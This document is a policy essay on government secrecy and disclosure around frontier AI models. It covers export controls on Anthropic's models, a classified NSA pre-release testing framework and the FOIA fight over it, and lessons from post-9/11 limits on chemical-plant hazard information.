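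Lawyers mostly doubt that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules, and a pending bill that would bring it under them. Commerce could reply that foreign companies use distillation to extract a model's abilities through its answers. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering a finished program to recover its source code, which is laborious but possible, and notes that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

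Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more open to the government's case. He suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop cyberattack tools. But he thinks the model's weights fit the law best, and controlling them would mainly affect a company's own foreign staff.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling less likely. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies. Commerce's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

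The directive was very effective at getting a product withdrawn but did little to keep facts secret. Anthropic remained free to describe the models, dispute the order and publish its own tests. The government's reasoning was harder to see because "is informed" letters are normally private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that such one-off letters leave the public uninformed about the threat. People could read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

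### Proposals for government-grade secrecy

Arnold's plan to treat the riskiest models as state secrets is more orderly. It calls for government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearances for staff, continuous security training, and a new classification system. A White House task force of laboratory executives, independent scientists and security officials would decide which models qualify, based on traits such as strategic planning and the tendency to keep their goals under pressure. Arnold wants the government to share the cost and doesn't think a full Manhattan Project is necessary.

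The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* raises concerns about models that companies haven't announced. The June letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could in principle have used a stronger successor. The institute, which is sympathetic to the Trump administration, wants companies to give the government access to unannounced models or report on them, perhaps monthly. That would inform officials without making the companies' own records secret.

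Arnold's plan would need an act of Congress, because an executive order can't classify information the government has no claim on. An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act would also start from a worse position than the original. In 1946 the government and its contractors held nearly all the knowledge about atomic bombs, but thousands of people in many countries already know how to train a large language model.

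Requiring security clearances could exclude much of the research talent at top AI companies. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of these companies' researchers are foreign nationals, and the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. The institute treats this as an insider threat. Rozenshtein thinks excluding these people would threaten America's lead and might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worry the government. Both concerns are reasonable, which is an argument for vetting the small number of people who can copy a model's weights instead of everyone who works on it.

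Classification would also slow down safety research, because any new document that restates a classified fact has to be marked as classified too. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. At an AI company, a single classified training method could appear in code, emails and test reports, and a safety researcher without a clearance would be unable to read any of them.

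Outside reviewers would lose access as well. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June letter would have required it, as a foreign body, to get a license to continue. RUSI argues that as models become more sophisticated, evaluators will need more access to help developers find security problems such as jailbreaks. The government could clear a few American reviewers, but they might be unable to publish even a conclusion like the one METR published in November.

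Congress could avoid much of this by protecting model weights and training methods more strongly, as Arnold wants, without classifying test results and safety failures.

### Which disclosure laws would still apply

If the company in the earlier example signed a Pentagon contract that made its next model classified, SB 53 would stop applying only to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the contract. The company would still have to publish its safety framework and report on its commercial models. It could withhold whatever the contract forbids it to disclose about the classified model. Its quarterly risk summaries to California's emergency officials would have to leave out classified results because those officials would normally lack clearances.

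The clause covers only contracts. If a secrecy order or another federal law required secrecy, the company would rely on its right under SB 53 to redact information to comply with other laws, and on the Constitution's rule that federal law overrides state law. An export control letter like the June one would hardly affect SB 53, because it doesn't forbid a company from publishing a safety report.

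Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the federal official who receives postponed transparency reports could hold a clearance and read about the classified model. In Europe, the company would still have transparency duties for any version it sold commercially, with redactions where American secrecy law required them. It would have no such duties for a model it supplied only to the Pentagon. Investors might see revenue from the contract in a securities filing without learning what the model could do.

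Employees would face the biggest change. An engineer who believed the company had broken its safety promises with the classified model could no longer safely take the score to California's attorney general. She would have to take it to someone cleared to receive it, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

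## The secret United States framework for testing frontier models

Officials have trouble making a private company's research secret, but they can keep their own rules secret just by not publishing them. In August 2026 the Trump administration kept its framework for testing frontier models before release secret this way. Executive Order 14409, which called for the framework, is public, so outsiders know roughly what the framework is for but much less about how it works.

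### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, along with a voluntary framework for early government access. For the company whose model broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks, the process would go roughly like this:

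1. While still developing the model, the company asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials assess the model with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
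4. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model next, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.
5. The company releases the model to everyone else.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners are due to receive it on October 1, the government can have it from September 1. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have the model before its public release. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to approved users for two weeks in the summer, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026).

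The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is worded loosely enough to support that reading. The NSA may well have the best people for both jobs, but a developer that thinks the director decided wrongly has no one else to ask for a review, and the order says it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. California's SB 53 covers both dangers.

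Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security points out that the president would have needed to rely on an existing statute to create a licensing system by order, and this order doesn't invoke one. When Trump signed it, the White House said in a statement carried by PBS that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

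Companies may not feel free to refuse. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and later that month OpenAI limited its own release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". De Mooy suspects that the laboratories have worked out that resisting is worse for them than complying. That seems plausible, though it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is afraid to refuse or glad of the NSA's help.

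### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials could easily do this because CAISI had no duty to publish. Its parent agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency.

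In a June 26 letter, which his office published, Senator Budd objected to the halt but not to the order. He praised the NSA's expertise as "world-class" and agreed that foreign theft and sabotage of AI are serious threats. He wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA, and argued that open results help the American industry improve because developers and independent testers build on each other's published findings.

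CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so either the halt had ended by then or it exempted Chinese models. If the concern is espionage, such an exemption would make some sense, because China can already test its own models. But Americans would then know more about the government's view of Chinese models than about its view of the models most Americans use.

### A finished framework that nobody could copy

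The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but doesn't say that the framework is classified, so outsiders had expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

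On August 4, officials presented the framework to selected companies. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to a September report by Axios (2026), so even the companies that took part have had to rely on memory. Despite this secrecy, officials also said they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the definition was like the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies review the models, which stay in high-security environments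 during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for company employees. The officials asked companies for models that are nearly ready for release, so the review may miss months in which a company runs the model in-house.

The limit on employees' use of unreleased models could be a valuable safety measure if it works. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that many earlier proposals have overlooked companies' own use of these models. But no outsider can check whether the limit is strict or whether it ends after 30 days.

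*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, although officials were considering adding them. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face break-in, which was such an incident, became public two weeks before the framework was finished.

### The lawsuit

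On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as authoritarian tendencies in American government, filed FOIA requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the program. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the government launched in July to coordinate the search for software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources".

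Protect Democracy sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to trust an administration that has already retaliated against AI companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asks the court to speed up the process because new models were already going through the review, and Congress and California were writing AI legislation without seeing the federal rules. The memorandum also argues that the order classifies only the benchmark.

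In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything was grayed out, though the pages did show that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

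The refusal came on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's list of what it withheld, which comes to 30 records and 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
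| 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice and internal deliberations. The government said it couldn't release even part of any record. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

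The list shows that officials began identifying trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework, so they were deciding who got the most powerful models before they had settled the rules. They drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The record they cited for the program's legal authority is a draft order that predates the final one Trump signed.

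### How strong are the exemptions?

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what happened in August. If it was already classified on August 4, the company employees who saw it needed clearances. If officials classified it after Protect Democracy's request, the Obama administration's order on classification required a senior official to direct that decision document by document. Officials may have met these requirements, but the public record doesn't show that they did. The letter to Protect Democracy said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", a strong claim about a document whose main parts the president described in a public order.

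The Exemption 3 claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects information companies share with the government about signs of cyberattacks and measures for stopping them. A seven-page set of rules written by officials doesn't obviously contain such information.

Under Exemption 5, agencies can usually withhold records of the discussions that lead to a policy but not the policy they adopt. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which is broader and can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply that privilege to a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. Protect Democracy could argue that a framework officials have shown to outside companies deserves even less protection.

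The government's best claim is probably that Exemption 4 covers the 28 messages, because a customer list is a standard example of confidential business information. But it could presumably still release the number of partners and their industries. A judge can also read withheld records privately, and the framework is only seven pages long.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. If the NSA published the twenty practice networks it uses, a developer could train its model on them, and the next score would measure memory as well as skill. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on public questions but not on a private test. This suggests that the worry is realistic, although the public and private tests covered different subjects.

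A foreign intelligence service would also learn which capabilities to pursue. If the NSA treats a model as dangerous once it can break into a certain kind of power-grid controller, a Chinese laboratory could try to build a model that can do the same, and Chinese hackers might take the threshold as a hint about where American grids are weak.

The tests may also reveal the NSA's own methods. The agency breaks into foreign networks, and a realistic benchmark might include software flaws that the NSA hasn't disclosed. Publishing these flaws would let foreign targets repair their systems, and would let criminals exploit the flaws before American companies could fix them.

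These are strong arguments for classifying the benchmark, which Protect Democracy hasn't requested, but they don't apply to a rule about when the 30 days start. The framework itself might contain a few sensitive details, such as where the government keeps unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials could black out the sensitive parts of the framework and release the rest.

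Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its models within days of announcing the program. This weakens another possible defense, that a voluntary program doesn't need public rules because nobody has to follow them.

### Does secrecy favor the largest companies?

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organizations, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to release the framework. The organizations accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

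*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument, and some evidence supports it. Three large laboratories commented on the draft, while companies that officials didn't invite to the August meeting had to guess at the result. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that big developers already have security teams and government contacts, while small ones may not even know when the framework applies to them. Choosing trusted partners from existing customer lists also helps companies that already have customers.

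But most small companies aren't near the frontier, and the framework doesn't seem to cover them. Nolan reports that some people think excluding open models could help companies that are catching up, because they will face fewer hurdles. Others worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. A company about to reach the frontier for the first time has the clearest complaint. It has to plan a release without knowing whether the NSA will want its model for a month, and it can't hire a lawyer who has read the rules. Semafor reports that such firms might not volunteer, which would defeat the purpose of the program.

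Secrecy also creates problems for allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says it is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with those governments. A British official who wants to test the next American model before release therefore doesn't know whether to ask the company or the White House.

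### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review powerful models before release. In her view, a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the review:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria?
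4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public be told, and when?

The order's public text explains only small parts of the framework. It lets the NSA director decide which models are covered and limits the government's access to 30 days, but it doesn't say when the 30 days begin or whether officials can extend them. About 100 organizations had early access to models by August, De Mooy reports, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The order doesn't create an appeal process or require public reporting.

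De Mooy wants each review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would explain each decision in writing. If they hadn't decided by the deadline, the company could release the model.

Under De Mooy's last rule, an official who discovered on the twenty-ninth day that a model could shut down a power grid would have very little time to act. But a company in a voluntary program can already, on paper, release its model whenever it likes, so the rule would mainly force the government to say which law it was using if it wanted to stop a release.

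Five Democratic senators asked the administration for similar answers in an August 3 letter, according to Campus Technology. They requested a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Such an annex is a simple way to keep secret details separate from rules that can be made public.

### The encryption precedent

The government has previously published the trigger for a national security control while keeping its methods secret. De Mooy cites encryption export rules, which publicly stated how long a key could be before a product needed special permission.

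Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the 1990s American companies could export many products with 40-bit keys fairly easily but faced much tighter controls on longer ones. Later rules drew the line at 56 bits:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 keys

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys, or 65,536 times as many

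A software company could see that its own design used 128-bit keys and know that the controls applied. It didn't need to know how fast the NSA's computers could search for a key or what shortcuts the agency's mathematicians had found, neither of which the NSA published.

Publishing the 40-bit limit revealed something about the NSA's abilities. People reasonably guessed that officials were relaxed about 40-bit keys because the NSA could break them. The government accepted this disclosure because exporters had to know the limit to comply with it.

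Publication also let outsiders show that the limit was out of date. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It could check about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The government loosened the rules substantially in January 2000.

AI has no number as good as key length, which a programmer chooses, because a developer can find out how well a model hacks only by testing it. De Mooy warns that companies can stay just under a threshold for training compute, the obvious substitute, and that better algorithms and later training can make a model much more capable without crossing it.

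She therefore suggests using a public threshold only to decide which models the government should examine, and leaving the final decision to a classified test. For example, officials could ask to see any model that used more than 10^26 operations or that broke into half the networks in a published hacking test. The company with fourteen out of twenty would know that it had to call the NSA, but it couldn't train for the NSA's own test because it wouldn't know what that test contained. Officials would have to update the public test often, since GPT-6 Astra already scores 100 percent on ExploitBench.

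The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public. The European Union hasn't had to reveal any secret hacking methods to publish those criteria.

### What the government could publish

Officials could divide most of the framework in the same way:

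| Part of the framework | Could be public | Could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Kinds of capability; a compute or test-score screen | Test networks, software flaws, scoring and exact threshold |
| Government access | Start date, maximum length, what happens at the end | Where the models are and how guards and logs protect them |
| Trusted partners | Criteria, number and industries | Names, where a partner would become a target |
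| Decisions and appeals | Possible outcomes, who hears an appeal, yearly totals | Technical findings about a model |
| Legal authority | The statute or power that officials rely on | Lawyers' confidential advice |

Whether to name the trusted partners is the hardest question. A list of banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to break into, especially if a small utility had weaker security than the AI company. But the partners also get a commercial advantage from the government, and without names it is hard to tell whether officials favored their friends. The government could publish the names once the model is on general sale, when early access no longer makes anyone a special target.

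If the government published yearly totals showing that it had reviewed nine models, restricted one and taken an average of 22 days per review, a Chinese laboratory would gain almost nothing. But a developer could plan its release around the 22 days, and a member of Congress could ask about the restricted model.

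## Restrictions on public hazard information after 11 September 2001

The federal government has divided hazard information into public and restricted parts since the late 1990s, when it decided what people could learn about chemical plants. There are now more than 25 years of results from its choices, a much longer period than any AI rule has existed.

### How chemical plants came to describe their worst accidents

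In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people living nearby. Congress responded in 1986 with a right-to-know law that requires American plants to report their chemical inventories to state and local officials and lets anyone ask to see them. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to also require plants that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans, which include an estimate of the harm a serious accident would cause beyond the plant's boundary. A plant might report that a ruptured chlorine tank could endanger people up to three miles away and that 20,000 people live within that distance.

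More than 15,000 facilities had to file risk management plans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the public to read them because it thought regulations alone wouldn't guarantee safety, according to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). Neighbors who knew about a hazard could press the company and local officials to reduce it. The EPA designed an electronic form so it could post the plans online.

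The FBI objected that posting the plans online would let anyone in the world search anonymously for the best American plant to attack. The EPA agreed to leave out the accident scenarios, but anyone could still have used FOIA to get them in electronic form and post them.

### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

Congress closed that route with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The act exempted the scenarios from FOIA for a year and required the president to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of disclosure before writing permanent rules. An official who willfully released scenarios without permission could be fined, up to a total of $1 million a year, but not imprisoned. Companies could still publish their own scenarios, and about 1,000 of them, roughly 7 percent of the total, told the EPA that they had.

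The EPA looked at an older public database of routine toxic emissions to estimate the benefits. Plants that journalists had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than other plants. Critics replied that economics and other regulations explained the cuts. Plants singled out for an unusually bad year also tend to look better afterward whatever anyone does. The EPA found that even plants with fairly low emissions made larger cuts if they had received bad press, which supports its case but doesn't prove it.

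The Justice Department's estimate of the risk was also uncertain. Terrorists had never succeeded in causing a chemical release at an American plant, although police had stopped two recent plots. One commenter pointed out that stadium capacities and baseball schedules would also help a terrorist find a crowd. The Justice Department and EPA answered that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can itself become a weapon. The agencies couldn't estimate how many lives they would save by posting the scenarios or by restricting them. They chose restrictions partly because posting the scenarios would help terrorists immediately, while plants would take time to become safer.

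Anyone who wants to read the scenarios must now visit a federal reading room. According to the EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* page, visitors must show photo identification and sign a form. They can read about up to ten facilities a month, and can take notes but not make photocopies. People who prove where they live or work can also see the scenarios for every plant that could affect that area. Thirteen states, including Virginia, Minnesota and Oregon, have no reading room on the EPA's list.

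One person reading ten scenarios a month would need 125 years to read 15,000, so the limit makes it hard to compile a national ranking of targets. It does much less to stop a terrorist who has already chosen a plant and is willing to show a driver's license. It also hinders a neighbor who wants to know whether her local plant is unusually dangerous, because she has to compare it with similar plants elsewhere. The agencies' own assessment had found that the scenarios were far more useful when people could make such comparisons.

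### What changed after the attacks

After September 11, 2001, agencies removed much more information. The EPA took the remaining parts of the risk management plans off its website, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily shut down its entire site. The Government Printing Office told libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies. ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003) reported that the EPA no longer supplied the plans directly to the public and was proposing to remove worst-case details from their executive summaries, which the 1999 law had left public. The EPA stopped requiring those details in 2004.

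The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information about critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to the Department of Homeland Security. The information is exempt from federal and state public records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither regulators nor private litigants can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

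The law gives companies a good reason to report weaknesses they could otherwise keep secret. Critics worried that a company could also hide an embarrassing hazard by reporting it voluntarily. That worry is somewhat overstated, because a company can't use the law to avoid a report that another law requires. Regulators can also still use the same facts if they obtain them independently, although they have to find them first.

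Congress was slower to regulate security at the plants themselves. The laws it passed soon after the attacks covered some facilities at ports and in the drinking water system but left many others unregulated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*. In 2006 Congress created a broader chemical security program, whose database hackers broke into in 2024. The program had its own secrecy category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which covered plants' vulnerability assessments, security plans and inspection records. Only people with training and a need to know could see this information.

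These rules sensibly protected the position of a plant's cameras or the weak point in its fence. But the department also didn't publish a list of the plants it regulated, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a dangerous plant had failed to report to the program.

### RAND's test of what attackers could use

The best evidence on the web removals comes from *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 RAND study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the US military and intelligence agencies. The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites for maps, satellite images, written descriptions of places and other geospatial information. They then picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about places such as power stations, dams and chemical plants.

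Data specialists first marked any dataset that looked relevant to an attacker. Then targeting experts, who had worked through a range of hypothetical attacks, judged how much each dataset would help. Finally, the team checked whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, for example from a company's website, a road map or a visit to the site.

| Result | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
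| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The large drop between the first two rows is probably the most important result. Nearly four-fifths of the datasets looked relevant to people who knew the data well but hadn't yet considered what an attacker needs. Most of these datasets gave only a site's general location, which an attacker could usually find in a phone book. Details of a site's internal layout and security were much more useful and much harder to find.

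Alternative sources could also be surprisingly good. The team found a scuba diving website that described the currents around one oil platform off California.

RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn since the attacks. They included all four from the third row, and none of the other 35 received a comparable rating. *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton, 2004) goes too far in concluding from the study that the removals were unnecessary, because the agencies did withdraw the four datasets that mattered most. But they also withdrew nearly nine others for each of those four, which was perhaps forgivable in the autumn of 2001 but is a poor basis for a permanent policy.

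The study's ratings were rough judgments, and passwords kept the researchers from opening two of the four most significant datasets. The study didn't cover information already withheld under FOIA for security reasons, so it provides little evidence about the accident scenarios. It also left out what an attacker could learn by combining sources, so it doesn't refute the mosaic argument. About 40 percent of the datasets with at least some significance were tools that helped users analyze or compare sites, which is mild evidence that combining information matters.

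RAND recommended that officials ask three questions about each dataset: whether an attacker could use it, whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere, and what the public would gain and lose from a restriction. Answering the first two comes close to measuring the dataset's added intelligence value. The third is the hardest to answer, and RAND found no good estimates of the value of public access.

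### West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a town of about 2,800 people, set off tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also wrecked a nearby nursing home, apartment building and school.

The secrecy rules had little to do with it. The company's risk management plan covered only ammonia, a different fertilizer, because the EPA had never put ammonium nitrate on the list of chemicals that such plans must cover. The plan's worst case was a leak of ammonia gas, so a resident who drove about 75 miles to the reading room in Dallas would not have learned about the danger from ammonium nitrate.

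That resident could have learned more under the right-to-know law of 1986. The company had told the state that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate in 2012, and anyone who knew the filing existed could have asked to see it. But the filing was an inventory and didn't explain that ammonium nitrate can explode in a fire or how far away people should stay.

The firefighters needed this information most. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the firefighters didn't understand the danger of an explosion and had not planned for a fire at the plant. It also found that they had only limited and inconsistent technical guidance available. Even if they had read the inventory that night, they probably wouldn't have learned from it that they should retreat.

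Regulators had missed the plant too. Federal workplace inspectors had last visited in 1985. The chemical security program required a report from anyone holding 400 pounds of certain kinds of ammonium nitrate, but the company had never filed one, although it held as much as 1,350 times that amount. Texas had the inventory in its files, and no secrecy rule stopped the state from sending it to the federal government, but nobody had compared the state's records with the program's.

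So neglect was mostly to blame. Secrecy may have done a little harm, because a journalist or a rival dealer could have noticed that West Fertilizer was missing from a public list of the plants in the security program.

In 2014, after the explosion, Texas attorney general Greg Abbott ruled that the state could withhold chemical inventories under a homeland security law passed after the 2001 attacks. He suggested that residents ask the plants directly. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that somebody had set the West fire deliberately, which others have disputed. The disaster had first been used to argue for telling neighbors more about chemical hazards, but after companies opposed to stricter federal rules cited the investigators' finding, it also became an argument for disclosing less.

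### The federal rules since West

The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes how the agency has changed its position on public access several times since the explosion. A January 2017 rule required plants to respond within 45 days to requests from the public for information about their chemical hazards. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the EPA withdrew that requirement, saying the earlier rule had "underweighted security concerns".

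The 2024 rule compromised by giving the right to ask only to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. This group includes most of the people who would have to evacuate, and the limit makes a national list harder to compile. Plants don't have to comply until May 2027.

On March 1, 2024, the EPA had also introduced an online tool that showed the location of each plant. According to an archived EPA page, the tool also covered the regulated chemicals, past accidents and emergency response. It left out the worst-case scenarios. Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reported that chemical industry lobbyists asked the second Trump administration to take the tool down, and that the EPA removed it late on a Friday in April 2025. A spokesperson said the agency was re-evaluating the tool and the regulations "to boost safety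 and competitiveness", according to Rogers (2025).

The removal would be hard to justify under RAND's second filter. The Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource* describes a replacement map that campaigners update about once a week and that also shows how close each plant is to schools and hospitals. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, which runs the map, lists other ways to get much of the same data, including FOIA requests. A terrorist who spent months planning an attack would easily find these sources, while a parent who checks only the EPA's website would miss them.

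The tool's accident histories could have been useful to neighbors. According to the EPA notice, 43 refineries use hydrogen fluoride, which is very toxic, in one common process, and six of them accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs from 2014 to 2023. The EPA uses this to argue that most of the refineries manage their risks well, which seems fair. But people living beside one of these refineries would like to know whether it is among the six with the highest accident costs.

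A few months after the tool's removal, an explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works near Pittsburgh killed two workers and injured ten. EHN's *Trump administration hid chemical risk data before deadly Pennsylvania plant explosion* notes that the tool had listed the plant. However, the workers already knew their jobs were dangerous, and there is no evidence that the tool would have saved them.

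In February 2026 the EPA proposed to revise the 2024 rule, including its provisions on public access. According to the Office of Management and Budget summary, the revision would give the public long-term access "while balancing site security concerns". The EPA's notice, in discussing public access, cites a Justice Department assessment of terrorism risk from April 2000, before the September 11 attacks and most of the modern internet. The proposal was still pending in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

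### How far the comparison with AI holds

A chemical plant stays in one place, and the danger it poses decreases with distance. Officials can therefore give more information to the people at risk than to everyone else, as they do through the reading rooms and the six-mile rule. The risk from an AI model isn't limited to one area, because someone could use a stolen copy to attack a hospital in any country. A warning that reaches everyone at risk will also reach foreign intelligence services.

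Ordinary people can also do less with a warning about AI. A family near a chemical plant can move away, learn an evacuation route or oppose a new school next door, but moving doesn't protect them from a model that breaks into computer networks. The people who can act are mostly security staff at banks, hospitals and utilities, who can repair their systems, and customers, researchers and legislators, who can put pressure on the developer. The trusted partners in the federal testing framework are the closest equivalent to a plant's neighbors. Both differences make the case for publishing details weaker for AI than for chemicals.

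Other differences favor openness. Engineers can estimate fairly well how far a chlorine cloud will travel, but nobody can estimate the harm a new model will do with similar confidence, so there is more to gain from letting outsiders check the developer's work. A terrorist can learn from an accident scenario where an attack would kill the most people, while a spy can learn from a hacking score which company has a model worth stealing, but not how to steal it. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights would be closer to a plant's security plan, and SB 53 requires only a general description.

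Information about AI also goes out of date faster than information about chemical hazards. A chlorine tank may stand in the same place for thirty years, while a model's score may have little intelligence value a year after the test because rivals have caught up. A rule that keeps AI test results secret should therefore expire unless officials justify renewing it with new evidence.

RAND's filters work well for AI if officials apply them to each fact separately. For the model that broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks, the second filter would allow officials to publish the score once the model is on sale, because a foreign service could then run its own tests. The score of an in-house model would go on to the third filter, and so would the design of the practice networks. Most of the public has no use for the design.

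The first-glance result in RAND's study is a warning for companies that redact their own reports under SB 53. Most of them know AI well but have never planned an intelligence operation, and many facts about a frontier model look dangerous to people with that background.

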